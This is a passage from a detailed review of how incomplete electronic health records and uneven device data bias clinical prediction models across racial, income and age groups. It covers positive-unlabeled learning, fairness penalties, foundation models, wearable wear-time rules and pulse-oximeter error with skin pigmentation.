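Calibration was better in the primary care cohort for all four groups, although the difference for Black men could be due to chance. The gap between Black and white women hardly changed. The score ranked patients about equally well in both samples.

In the convenience sample, diagnoses of heart attack and stroke rose abruptly just after follow-up began. Many of these patients had probably entered the data because they were already ill. Ten-year risk was 10.6% in the convenience sample and 8.0% in the primary care cohort, even though fewer patients in the convenience sample had conditions such as diabetes.

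Requiring primary care did not reduce the share of Black or Hispanic patients in this system. Black patients made up 7.0% of the primary care cohort in the heart attack and stroke analysis and 6.2% of the convenience sample, and Hispanic patients made up 4.7% and 4.5%. The rule still excludes people of every race who use the emergency department instead of a regular doctor. A score that is well calibrated in the primary care cohort may be badly calibrated for them, so whether the cohort is less biased depends on where the hospital plans to use the score.

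### Learning from partly recorded outcomes

Positive-unlabeled learning treats a recorded outcome as certain and a blank as unknown, whereas ordinary training assumes a blank means nothing happened. The simplest version assumes that the record captures the same share $\pi$ of outcomes for everyone, so dividing a model's predictions by $\pi$ corrects them.

When observability varies between groups, each group needs its own $\pi$, which can be hard to estimate. For Hispanic dialysis patients at Duke, Yan and colleagues' interval for $\pi$ is so wide that the true readmission rate could be anywhere from 18% to 48%.

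Another approach borrows complete outcomes from a different set of patients. Doctors may want a model trained on this year's patients, for whom only a few months of outcomes are available, while patients from several years ago have complete outcomes but received different care. Sonntag, Behrens and Schmidt-Thieme (2022), in *Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation*, introduced the general problem and tested a solution on images. In the dissertation described earlier, Yan developed a method for health records that works in four steps:

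1. An encoder, a neural network that condenses each record into a list of numbers, and a classifier that turns those numbers into a risk both train on the older patients.
2. A copy of the encoder processes the recent patients. Another network tries to distinguish recent patients from older ones by their numbers, and training adjusts the copy to make this harder.
3. A further network compares older patients who did not have the outcome with recent patients who have no recorded outcome. Training makes these groups overlap but lets some recent patients differ, since they may have the outcome later.
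4. Training also pushes the classifier's predictions up for recent patients who already have a recorded outcome.

Yan first predicted death within a year of an emergency visit, using patients from 2018 as the earlier group and patients from 2021 as the recent one. A model trained only on the 2018 patients had an AUROC of 0.869 for the 2021 patients. The new method reached 0.909 with only 90 days of outcomes from 2021, slightly better than the 0.907 of a model trained on a full year of outcomes. The second test used data from children born in 2014 to help predict autism, ADHD and other developmental conditions in children born in 2017. With six months of outcomes, the AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.818 for a model trained on complete outcomes.

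These results are impressive because doctors make most of the diagnoses after the first six months. However, Yan found that the fourth step can make calibration worse, so a hospital would need to recalibrate the model before using its predictions to decide whom to treat.

In both tests, outcomes were missing because follow-up was short, not because patients went to other hospitals. Care at other hospitals leaves more outcomes missing for some groups than for others, while short follow-up leaves out late outcomes for everyone. Yan tested the method with different rates of missing labels in two groups, but that test used images of handwritten digits. The method also assumes that outcomes for the earlier patients are complete. If the hospital's records have always missed strokes treated at other hospitals, the older data will carry that error into the new model.

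### Training for equal errors

Developers can also add a penalty for unequal performance between groups to the training objective. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a penalty with three types of data: demographics, structured clinical data and doctors' notes. FAME measures how unequal the errors would be between groups if a model used each type of data alone, then gives more weight to the types with smaller differences.

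For each group $s$, the measure of inequality is

$$D_s=\frac{E_s-E}{\max(E,\,1-E)}$$

where $E_s$ is the group's error rate and $E$ is the overall rate. If the model is wrong for 12% of a group and 10% of all patients, $D_s$ is 0.02/0.9, or about 2.2%. FAME squares these values before adding them up, because otherwise a group with more errors than average could cancel out a group with fewer.

Hooman and colleagues tested the method on 33,721 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. Of the methods they compared it with, the simplest, a model with no demographic inputs, had the smallest disparity.

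| Task | AUROC, FAME | AUROC, no demographics | Error disparity, FAME | Error disparity, no demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.44% | 0.79% |
| Stay of a week or more | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02% | 0.55% |
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.84 | 0.78 | 2.77% | 1.29% |

FAME did better on both measures for predicting death. The perfect score for length of stay probably reflects leakage, since nobody can tell from a patient's first day exactly who will stay a week. For ventilation, FAME had more than twice the error disparity of the simpler model, but it did better on a second fairness measure, which compares false-positive and true-positive rates between groups. Which model looks fairer can therefore depend on the measure used.

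*Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* (Zhang, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that drew attention in August 2026 for cutting missed diagnoses in marginalized patients. The method uses images of skin and eyes, not health records. For each image, it calculates the gap between the model's score for the correct diagnosis and its highest score for any other diagnosis. It then penalizes differences between patient groups in how these gaps are distributed. Developers need patients' demographic data to train the model, but clinics can use the model without it.

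On skin images, the largest gap in sensitivity between any two groups fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, while AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. The groups were defined by sex and three age bands, not race. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups worked almost as well, with a gap of 28 points and the same AUROC.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's counts of missed cancers imply a smaller change, from about 28 points to 20. The two youngest groups in the test set also had only 13 and 8 cancers, so detecting one more cancer in the smaller group would raise its sensitivity by 12.5 points. For glaucoma, where patients were also grouped as white or non-white, the gap fell from 41 to 31 points and AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

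Both methods calculate their penalties from the labels in the training data, so they depend on those labels being correct. This is less of a problem for skin cancer, which a laboratory can confirm from tissue. But fairness training can't correct for readmissions missing from a hospital's records, even if one group has many more missing readmissions than another.

### Do foundation models escape the problem?

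An EHR foundation model typically learns by predicting hidden or future events in each patient's record. This could help small groups, because the model may learn from everyone's data how diseases and drugs relate and then need fewer labeled examples from each group.

However, a foundation model learns to predict only the events that were recorded. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026), Zheng argues that training on raw records risks building their biases into the model, and so into every later use of it. For example, staff may record a diagnosis only when billing requires it, so how common a disease appears can depend on who pays for the care. Zheng also points out that the advantage of pretraining has shrunk on benchmark tasks with few labels or with differences between patient groups, the conditions in which small groups would need it most.

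Zheng proposes identifying low-quality or biased records before training, and having the model return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes along with its prediction. Doctors could then check whether those patients resemble their own. The paper is a proposal with hypotheses to test, so it doesn't establish how much bias foundation models inherit. Deleting the poor records could also do harm, because it would again select patients by how complete their records are.

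Pooling data from more hospitals doesn't combine a patient's records unless the developer links them. Suppose 1,000 people have atrial fibrillation diagnosed at one hospital, and 50 of them have a stroke within a year. Half of those 50 go to a second hospital, which has no record of their atrial fibrillation. Without linkage, the pooled data would contain 25 strokes among the 1,000 people with atrial fibrillation and another 25 among people with no recorded atrial fibrillation. A model trained on this data would estimate the first group's risk as 2.5% instead of 5%. Adding a hundred such pairs of hospitals would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 2.5%.

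Researchers can measure how pretraining affects performance gaps by comparing the same network with and without it. *Are ECG Foundation Models Always Better?* (2026) does this for predicting heart failure from ECGs. It compares a model pretrained on about 1.5 million ECGs with two models trained from scratch, one using the same network and one using a different network. For each model, it calculates the largest difference in ranking performance between sexes and between racial groups. A similar test on health records would need claims or another outside source to fill in missing outcomes. Otherwise, a foundation model could score well by learning which patients return to the hospital that keeps the records.

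## Which gaps can continuous device data fill?

A Fitbit counts steps every day, including the weeks or months between appointments when nothing enters the health record. *The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) reports step counts for 61 people who had a lower limb fracture. About a month after the injury, they were taking 40% fewer steps than usual, and they took several months to return to near their usual level. A hospital's record of the same injury might contain a fracture code and a few follow-up visits.

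### From sensor to model input

The main kinds of device differ in what they measure and how often.

| Device | What it measures | How often | Possible model inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist wearable | Steps, heart rate, sleep | Every minute for steps and heart rate, every night for sleep | Average daily steps, trend in resting heart rate |
| Home blood pressure cuff | Blood pressure | When the patient uses it, often once or twice a day | Average and highest pressure over two weeks |
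| Continuous glucose monitor | Glucose in the fluid under the skin | Every few minutes | Average glucose, share of time above a limit |
| Implanted cardiac device | Heart rhythm | Continuously | Whether atrial fibrillation occurred, and for how long |
| Bedside monitor | Heart rate, blood pressure, breathing, oxygen | Continuously | Hourly averages, lowest oxygen level |

These inputs have been processed several times. In *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data*, Lederer, Breton and colleagues (2023) explain that a Fitbit has a motion sensor and an optical sensor that detects the pulse by shining light into the skin. Its built-in software converts the sensor signals into steps and heart rates, and researchers usually get only the converted values. Fitbit regularly updates the software, so the same walk could produce a different step count after an update.

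Researchers then have to reduce months of values to a row of numbers. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for models of ten diseases in *Beyond the Clinic*. They counted a day as valid only if it had at least four hours of recorded sleep and a plausible heart rate. From the year before each person's index date, they chose the 180-day window with the most valid days. They calculated the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and trend of each measure, which gave 221 inputs per person. The trend can reveal changes too slow to notice from day to day. For example, a resting heart rate that rises by 0.02 beats per minute each day is 3.6 beats per minute higher after 180 days. The team also tried a foundation model for time series, but predictions from its output had an AUROC about 0.04 lower on average than predictions from these simple summaries.

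A short recording can misrepresent someone's habits. Fulda, Waxse and colleagues (2026), in *11 million days of longitudinal Fitbit data reveal novel future health insights*, measured how repeatable step counts are on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.68 for a single day and 0.90 for an average over 60 days, with little improvement after the first 30 days.

### Matching devices to gaps

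Devices are best suited to correcting uneven measurement. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every 15 minutes produces 96 a day, whether or not a doctor is worried about the patient. But clinicians decide who gets an implanted device, and often who gets a glucose monitor, so their judgment still affects which patients have data. People also take wearables off, which creates new gaps.

Devices can fill in some missing outcomes, such as undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure or high glucose. They can't show that a patient was readmitted to another hospital, and a step counter can't establish that its wearer had a stroke.

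Missing history is harder to recover, because a device measures nothing before someone starts using it. Fitbit owners are a partial exception, since they can donate years of stored data. All of Us has Fitbit data from as early as 2009, although the program began enrolling people in 2017, but those data don't include diagnoses, operations or prescriptions. A monitor may detect a chronic condition that another clinic has diagnosed, but it may miss one that treatment controls. If another clinic prescribes a woman two blood pressure drugs, her home readings may be normal, and a model without the prescriptions would treat her like someone who has never had high blood pressure.

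People who have neither a doctor nor a device remain missing from the data. A health system can hand out devices, but it first has to find the people who need them.

### Atrial fibrillation

Black Americans are diagnosed with atrial fibrillation less often than white Americans, despite having more of its major risk factors and more strokes. Either fewer of them have the condition or clinicians miss it more often in Black patients. Heckbert, Austin and colleagues investigated this in *Differences by Race/Ethnicity* (2020), using participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA). Between 2000 and 2002, MESA enrolled 6,814 Americans without known cardiovascular disease. Of these, 1,556 wore an ECG monitor for up to 14 days between 2016 and 2018, at an average age of 74.

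| Group | Diagnosed by clinicians over 14.4 years | Detected by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Black | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Hispanic | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Chinese | 9.9% | 5.2% |

Clinicians had diagnosed the condition in Black participants just over half as often as in white participants, but the monitors detected it at nearly the same rate in both groups. This suggests clinicians missed more cases among Black participants.

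The two columns count overlapping but different groups of people. A 14-day monitor misses anyone whose heart rhythm stays normal for those two weeks. If a man has atrial fibrillation on average one day in 30, at random, the monitor has a 38% chance of detecting it. It may also miss patients whose treatment is working. If clinicians had already diagnosed and treated more of the white participants, the monitors would have found less atrial fibrillation in that group, making the groups look more alike than they are.

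The sample was also small. The percentages imply that the monitor detected atrial fibrillation in about 45 white and 25 Black participants. With so few cases, the true rate for Black participants could be anywhere from almost 4 percentage points below the rate for white participants to 2 points above it.

Other monitoring studies have had mixed results. The American College of Cardiology's *Racial Differences in Device-Detected Incident AF* (2024) summarizes a study of 88,427 patients with pacemakers, defibrillators or similar implants and no earlier atrial fibrillation. After adjustment for age, sex and other diseases, Black patients developed it at 1.02 times the rate of white patients, which agrees with the MESA result. The adjusted figure is the relevant one for a prediction model that already uses age and diagnoses. However, white patients had the higher rate among people with pacemakers,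 and Black patients had the higher rate among people with defibrillators, so the overall ratio depends on the mix of devices.

Studies of stroke patients mostly disagree with MESA. *Racial Differences in the Incidence of Atrial Fibrillation After Cryptogenic Stroke* (Laslett, Haddad and colleagues, 2021) followed patients who received an implanted monitor after an unexplained stroke. Black patients developed atrial fibrillation at about half the rate of white patients. In Britain, *Ethnic Contrasts in Stroke Risk Factors and the Atrial Fibrillation Paradox* (2025) found atrial fibrillation in 8.5% of non-white and 21.4% of white patients during a period when outpatients had systematic heart monitoring. The non-white figure represents only 21 people.

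Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Post-stroke atrial fibrillation detection with insertable cardiac monitors in older adults*, studied 9,284 Medicare patients who received an implanted monitor after a stroke or similar event. Within a year, 16.5% of Black patients and 25.2% of white patients were newly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. Among patients still being followed without a diagnosis at 90 days, no one had checked the device's data for 18.8% of Black patients and 13.7% of white patients. Accounting for the number of checks did not change the result, and Black patients still received diagnoses at 0.64 times the rate of white patients. But these diagnoses came from insurance claims, so the study would miss an episode that a monitor recorded and no clinician entered, and a monitor's findings can't correct a label until someone transfers them to the data used for training.

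Stroke patients may also give a misleading picture of the wider population. Suppose atrial fibrillation is equally common in two groups of equal size and causes 50 strokes in each, while other causes produce 150 strokes in the first group and 300 in the second. Atrial fibrillation then accounts for 25% of strokes in the first group but only 14% in the second. High blood pressure, which is more common in Black Americans, could produce this pattern.

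Selection can also make a gap seem to shrink. *Assessing ascertainment bias in atrial fibrillation across US minority groups* (Hulstaert, Boehme and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims to compare all insured adults with those who had recently had a stroke, whose heart rhythm doctors usually monitor. Among all insured adults, the rate of diagnosed atrial fibrillation was 46% lower in Asian patients than in white patients, but after a stroke it was only 22% lower. For Hispanic patients, the difference fell from 65% to 24%. Better detection may explain the smaller gaps, but so may age. The rates are not adjusted for age, and more than three-quarters of the stroke patients were 65 or older, compared with less than a fifth of all insured adults.

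Heart monitor data corrects an input to a model that predicts stroke, and the label for a model that predicts atrial fibrillation. An atrial fibrillation model trained on MESA's clinical diagnoses, with race as an input, would put Black participants' average risk about 40% below white participants' risk. Most of that difference would be an error if MESA's monitor results are accurate, but much of it would be real if the stroke studies' findings apply to everyone. The evidence is too mixed to justify setting the groups' risks equal. A developer would need monitor data from people like those whose risk the model will predict.

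### Blood pressure after childbirth

Blood pressure in women with pregnancy-related hypertension usually peaks three to six days after birth, when most have gone home, and often causes no symptoms. *Comparing standard office-based follow-up with text-based remote monitoring* (Hirshberg, Downes and Srinivas, 2018) reports a randomized trial with 206 such women at a Philadelphia hospital. Half had an appointment for a blood pressure check four to six days after birth. The others took home an automatic cuff and received reminders to text in their readings twice a day for two weeks. Very high readings triggered an alert to a doctor.

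Within ten days, the researchers had at least one reading for 92.2% of the texting group and 43.7% of the office group. The Hospitalist (2019) reported plans for an analysis by race, which Hirshberg, Sammel and Srinivas (2019) published later that year.

| Women with at least one reading | Black women | Other women |
|---|---|---|
| Office visit | 33% | 70% |
| Text messages | 93% | 91% |

The overall rate implies that the office group had about 73 Black women and 30 others. With so few women, the gap of 37 percentage points could plausibly be as small as 17 or as large as 57, but it is still strong evidence of a difference. Because the trial assigned women at random, the program very probably caused the increase in readings for Black women. The program combined a free cuff with reminders and medical supervision, so a cuff alone might have worked less well.

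The cuff corrects an input if a model uses blood pressure to predict a complication, and the label if the model predicts severe high blood pressure after birth. Suppose 20% of women in both groups develop severe high blood pressure, and the hospital finds every case among women who come to the office but none among the rest. With the attendance rates in the trial, the record would show the condition in 6.6% of Black women and 14% of others. A model trained on those labels would estimate that Black women have less than half the risk of other women, even though the true risks are equal. A hospital using that model would direct follow-up away from Black women, whose cases it was already missing more often.

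More readings also raise the chance of finding a high one. Of the 95 women who texted in readings, 24 (25%) had at least one in the severe range, compared with 7 of the 45 (16%) who came to the office. The texting group sent an average of 16 readings each. If a woman's pressure is in the severe range 2% of the time, a single reading has a 2% chance of showing it, but 16 independent readings have a 28% chance. A model that uses each patient's highest recorded pressure should therefore account for the number of readings if it combines home and office data. Otherwise, patients who are measured more often may appear to have more severe disease.

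The women's texts went to a separate research platform, so a hospital would have to copy them into its EHR before a model there could use them. *Racial Differences in Postpartum Blood Pressure Trajectories*, which studied a similar program, also warns that participants' self-reported values may be inaccurate.

### HbA1c and average glucose

HbA1c is a blood test that measures the share of hemoglobin with glucose attached. Doctors use it to estimate average glucose over the past two to three months, and a result of 6.5% or higher usually indicates diabetes. Even when a patient's record includes the test, the same result can correspond to different glucose levels in different groups.

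Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, compared 104 Black and 104 white people with type 1 diabetes. Participants wore a glucose monitor that took a reading every 15 minutes for up to 12 weeks, according to HealthDay's *Glycation of Hemoglobin Differs by Race* (2017). Over the full 12 weeks, that is about 8,000 readings per person.

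Mean HbA1c was 9.1% in Black participants and 8.3% in white participants. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 percentage points higher in Black participants (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6). About half of the 0.8-point gap therefore came from a difference between the groups in how HbA1c relates to glucose. The rest presumably came from higher glucose, so replacing HbA1c with glucose monitor data would shrink the gap but not remove it.

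A larger study of type 2 diabetes, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Relationship Between Average Glucose Levels and HbA1c Differs by Race/Ethnicity*, found much the same. The study used monitor data from 1,454 participants in a drug trial. HbA1c was 0.2 to 0.6 points higher in Black patients than in white patients with the same average glucose. Comparing HbA1c with fasting glucose, which a laboratory measures in blood, gave a similar result, so a fault in the monitors is unlikely to explain the difference.

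The two studies provide conflicting evidence about the cause. Bergenstal and colleagues suggest that glucose may attach to hemoglobin at different rates in the two groups. They found no significant racial difference for glycated albumin, a blood protein with glucose attached, which fits that explanation. The larger study did find a difference for glycated albumin, so different rates of attachment to hemoglobin may not fully explain the results.

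A glucose monitor corrects the input to a model that uses HbA1c to predict a complication such as kidney disease. It can also correct the label if a model defines diabetes as an HbA1c of 6.5% or higher. For example, a white patient and a Black patient with the same average glucose might have HbA1c results of 6.3% and 6.7%. Only the Black patient would be labeled as having diabetes, and a model trained on many such labels would overestimate diabetes in Black patients. In MESA and the postpartum trial, by contrast, disease in Black patients appeared rarer in the records than in the device data.

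It is uncertain how often HbA1c produces wrong labels near the cut-off, because everyone in the two studies already had diabetes, and Bergenstal and colleagues had too few participants with results below 6.5% to draw conclusions about them. The 0.4-point difference is also an average, so subtracting it from every Black patient's result would correct some results and make others worse, whereas a glucose monitor measures each patient's glucose directly.

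### How much does device data improve predictions?

Wang and colleagues measured the gain in All of Us participants who had shared both EHRs and Fitbit data. For each of ten diseases, they trained models on EHRs alone, Fitbit data alone and the two together, then tested them on the same held-out people. For six of the diseases, the table compares the AUROC of the better of two EHR-only models with that of the best combined model.

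| Disease | Record alone | Fitbit summaries alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.751 | 0.790 | 0.873 |
| High cholesterol | 0.691 | 0.804 | 0.808 |
| Hypertension | 0.722 | 0.807 | 0.829 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.794 |
| Depression | 0.767 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| Heart failure | 0.862 | 0.778 | 0.881 |

Adding Fitbit data raised AUROC by an average of 0.089 across the ten diseases. The gains ranged from 0.019 for heart failure to 0.122 for diabetes. By comparison, the choice of lookback window changed AUROC by at most 0.038 in Hardin and Reps's study.

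The study's design probably inflates these gains. The team compared the better of two record-only models with the best of six combined models, and the best of a larger group is more likely to score high by chance. For diabetes, a different way of combining the same two kinds of input scored 0.819 instead of 0.873, which would cut the gain almost in half. The test sets were also small. The depression set had 487 people, about 72 of whom developed depression. The paper's extremely small p-values come from resampling the same test patients 100 times, which makes the gains look much more certain than they are.

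The index dates could also have raised the models' accuracy. For people who developed a disease, the index date was the day before its first sign in the record. For everyone else, it was the day before their last EHR entry, which would usually be later. A model could therefore gain accuracy by picking up on the year rather than signs of the disease. Fitbit data contain clues to the year, such as the drop in walking that Patten and colleagues found when the pandemic began in early 2020. Health records also contain such clues, including codes for COVID vaccines, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain the Fitbit clues explain.

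An AUROC of 0.804 for predicting high cholesterol from a wristband alone is surprising. Inactivity and poor sleep may be real signs of risk, but the labels came from recorded diagnoses and prescriptions, which people have only if they have been tested, so the Fitbit data may partly predict who gets a cholesterol test. Adding device data corrected the model's inputs but left any errors in the recorded labels.

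Some participants may also have been walking less because they were already ill. The models predicted disease from one day before its first sign in the record, so part of what they detected may be illness that a doctor was about to diagnose. Fulda and colleagues linked a year's average step count to 389 existing conditions but only 61 new ones. Some of that difference is because they had more cases of existing disease to analyze, but illness can reduce activity as well as result from inactivity.

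Wang and colleagues do not report calibration, so it is unclear whether adding Fitbit data made the predicted risks more accurate.

The evidence is mixed in intensive care, where the record is already detailed. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) used data from the first six hours of a stay to predict death within 30 days. In 9,806 test patients, adding ECG measurements or clinical notes to the structured record did not improve predictions, even among patients who had an ECG. But an ordinary ECG lasts only seconds, so the study did not test continuous monitoring.

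*MultiCardioNet* (2026) combined structured records with 24 hours of vital signs and radiology reports. It predicted early death or the start of drugs that raise blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.901, higher than models using any one of the three sources. Because the combined model added both vital signs and radiology reports, the comparison doesn't show how much the vital signs alone helped. Most outcomes were decisions to start a drug, so the model may partly predict what doctors do.

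Device data should add the most when a patient's record contains little recent information. Intensive care staff already chart vital signs many times a day, so another sensor may repeat much of what they have entered. Someone who sees a doctor once a year has far more to gain from a home monitor, if they have one and use it.

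## Who is left out of device data, and do sensors work equally well on everyone?

Device data can improve predictions only for people who have a device, share its data, wear it, and have skin that the sensor can read accurately. Each requirement excludes some people, and most disproportionately exclude people with low incomes or poor health.

### Getting a device

In the National Cancer Institute's 2024 mailed survey of a nationally representative sample of US adults, 40.9% had used a wearable to track their health in the past year, according to Goldman, Kortowich and Nagra's *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults* (2026). The paper's comparison of users and non-users implies a rate of about 52% among adults with household incomes of $75,000 or more and 32% among the rest. The rate was about 30% among people in fair or poor health,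 compared with 43% among everyone else. *Wearable Device Adoption, Physical Activity, and Health Data Sharing* also found an income gap among 1,062 cancer survivors. Those with household incomes below $35,000 a year made up 19.3% of wearable users and 35.3% of non-users.

Users were also younger, with an average age of 44.9 compared with 51.5 for non-users. Wearable ownership falls more steeply with age in Germany. *Consumer Wearable Usage to Collect Health Data Among Adults Living in Germany* reports that 31% of people in their thirties owned a wearable, compared with about 7% of those in their seventies and 2% of those aged 80 or over. A stroke model trained on wearable data would therefore have few examples from the ages at which most strokes happen.

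Patients usually need a prescription for a continuous glucose monitor. *Inequity in Continuous Glucose Monitor (CGM) Prescribing Behaviors in Primary Care* studied over 11,000 adults with type 2 diabetes in a New York hospital system that serves many low-income patients. Doctors rarely prescribed monitors, even to eligible patients on insulin. Patients on Medicaid, Spanish speakers and older patients were less likely to get a prescription, although public insurance in New York widely covers the monitors. Race made no significant difference after adjustment for insurance and other factors.

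That adjustment helps identify the cause, but the resulting data may still not represent each race equally. If a hospital's Black and Hispanic patients are more often on Medicaid, a smaller share of them will have monitors. At a primary care clinic in Florida, *Characterizing Continuous Glucose Monitoring Prescription Patterns Between 2020 and 2024* found that about 22% of patients in each racial group got a prescription, and younger patients were more likely to get one. Neither study is strong evidence about the country as a whole.

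### Sharing the data

Most wearable users say they would share their data with a doctor, but far fewer have. *Usage Trends and Data Sharing Practices of Healthcare Wearable Devices* found that 78.4% of 2,020 US users were willing, and 26.5% had done so in the past 12 months. Sharing rates differed by age, race and gender. If 26.5% also applied to the users in Goldman and colleagues' survey, only about 11% of all adults would have shared wearable data with a doctor. Some of them may have only shown the doctor their phone during an appointment, which adds nothing to the health record.

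Research programs face the same problem. According to *Daily steps offset risks of sedentary behavior*, 58,527 of more than 633,000 All of Us participants, or about 9%, had shared Fitbit data. *11 million days of longitudinal wearable data reveal novel future health insights* found that the people who shared were more often women, and less often Black or Hispanic, than participants with health records overall. All of Us also gave Fitbits to some participants. Compared with people who already owned one, this group included more people with incomes under $35,000 and fewer white people, and it walked less, so a model trained only on owners would learn from a more active group.

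### Wearing it

*Population differences in wearable device wear time* (Hurwitz, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,901 All of Us participants who already owned a Fitbit. Of these, 81.2% were white and 1.2% had no health insurance, far below the national rate.

The share of days on which participants wore their Fitbits was 6.2 percentage points lower for Hispanic participants than for white participants, and 6.5 points lower for uninsured participants than for insured ones. Black and Hispanic participants also wore them for about half an hour less per day than white participants. Wear time rose with income and education, and men wore their Fitbits more than women did. Older people are less likely to own a wearable, but participants in their sixties wore theirs more consistently than those in their twenties.

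These gaps are modest, perhaps because everyone in the study had chosen to buy a Fitbit and donate its data. *Association of Demographic and Socioeconomic Indicators With the Use of Wearable Devices* (Kim, Jenness and colleagues, 2023) found larger gaps in a US study of brain development, which offered free Fitbits to 10,414 children with an average age of 12 and asked them to wear the device for 21 days. About 77% of white children and 59% of Black children took part.

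Even when the devices were free, their use differed greatly by race and household income. Among children who shared data, a quarter of the Black children had stopped by day 16, compared with day 21, the end of the study, for white children. In households with incomes under $25,000, a quarter had stopped by day 15. After adjustment for household income, parents' education and other factors, Black children also wore the device for 43 fewer hours than white children over 20 days, or about two hours less per day. The median for all children was 401 hours.

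### Minimum-wear rules

Researchers often discard any day on which someone wore the device for less than ten hours, because a low step count might only mean that the person wasn't wearing it. This is a completeness filter applied to days instead of patients. Some studies add further conditions. *Daily steps offset risks of sedentary behavior* also dropped months with 15 or fewer valid days. *Cardiac rhythm development*, which used Fitbit data from the same children's study, required at least three days with ten hours of heart rate data spread across all four quarters of the day.

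A small difference in wear time between groups can become a larger difference in how much of their data remains. For example, if daily wear averages 10.5 hours in one group and 10 in another, with a day-to-day standard deviation of two hours in both, a rule that requires at least ten hours of wear per day keeps about 60% of the first group's days and 50% of the second's.

Small studies can also lose a large share of their participants. *Towards Objective Estimation of Physical Functioning Status in Breast-Cancer Patients* (2026) required one complete week of data within about a month before or after a clinic visit. Mainly because of that rule, the sample fell from 57 patients to 23 and from 53 healthy volunteers to 20.

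Strict wear-time rules don't always change the makeup of a sample much. In *OpenMHC* (2026), requiring 18 hours of wear a day cut the sample from 11,894 people to 2,920, but average age rose only from 44.4 to 46.1 and the share of men fell from 77.1% to 75.5%. The share with cardiovascular disease rose from 10.9% to 14.1%, so here the rule kept a higher proportion of sicker people. The comparison does not include race or income.

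Hurwitz and colleagues tested ways to keep the data that a ten-hour rule would discard. They estimated how many fewer steps people with major depression take than people without it. The rule excluded 74.4% of the days for people with depression and 20.9% of the days for those without it.

| Method | Days kept | Fewer steps with depression (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour rule | 72.8% | 999 a day (727 to 1,271) |
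| Adjust for hours worn | 100% | 796 a day (551 to 1,041) |
| Divide steps by hours worn | 78.8% | 55 an hour (34 to 76) |
| Match days with equal hours worn | 7.1% | 402 a day (−25 to 828) |

The second method, which Hurwitz and colleagues favor for retaining data, is a regression with hours worn as an input:

$$\text{steps}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{depression}+\beta_2\,\text{hours worn}+\dots$$

It compares a day with four hours of wear with other four-hour days, so no day has to be discarded. The team also tried every minimum wear time from one hour to ten, but wear time still differed between people with and without depression at each minimum, so the usual filter doesn't make the two groups comparable.

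The method recovers less data than it appears to in the table. It keeps 181,668 days that the ten-hour rule would discard. But dividing steps by hours worn excludes only the days with no recorded wear, and there are 141,688 of those. Nearly four-fifths of the recovered days therefore contain no activity data. The remaining 40,000 or so are 6% of the total.

Another weakness is how Hurwitz and colleagues defined wear. They counted an hour as worn only if it included at least one step, so an hour spent sitting still with the Fitbit on was counted as not worn. Because depression makes people less active, adjusting for hours worn may remove part of the real difference in activity. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using heart rate readings to detect wear.

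The figure of 74.4% is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The share of days on which people wore their Fitbits was 6 percentage points lower for those who reported depressive symptoms than for those who didn't, but 60 points lower for those diagnosed with major depression. In a separate comparison, people with mental disorders as a whole wore their Fitbits on more days than people with no chronic disease. Hurwitz and colleagues suggest that the gap is larger for diagnosed patients because their symptoms are worse, but a difference in how the analyses counted days seems at least as likely.

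A prediction model can use the same idea by taking hours worn as an input alongside steps, so it can treat 3,000 steps in four hours differently from 3,000 steps in sixteen. The cautions about testing patterns apply here too, since people stop wearing devices for reasons unrelated to their health.

### How light measures blood

Most wearables and all pulse oximeters rely on photoplethysmography, which detects the pulse with light. A small lamp shines into the skin, and a sensor measures how much light returns or, in a fingertip clip, passes through. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the arteries. This blood absorbs light, so less reaches the sensor, and the device counts these dips to calculate the pulse rate.

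To estimate oxygen, a pulse oximeter uses red light at a wavelength of 660 nanometers and infrared light at 940. Blood that is low in oxygen absorbs more of the red light and less of the infrared. For each color, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then takes the ratio of the two results:

$$R=\frac{AC_{\text{red}}/DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}}/DC_{\text{infrared}}}$$

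A higher $R$ means less oxygen. The device converts $R$ to a percentage with a calibration curve, which manufacturers derive from measurements on volunteers.

Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, and it absorbs more red than infrared. Dividing by the steady signal seems to cancel only part of this effect, though in principle it should cancel all of it because melanin doesn't pulse. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. As a result, $R$ rises less than it should when oxygen falls, and the reading stays too high. This would explain why the error grows as patients get sicker.

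### Hidden low oxygen

Sjoding and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with oxygen saturation measured in arterial blood. According to the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur*, among patients with readings of 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients had a true saturation below 88%. The study used race as a stand-in for skin tone, which varies widely within any racial group.

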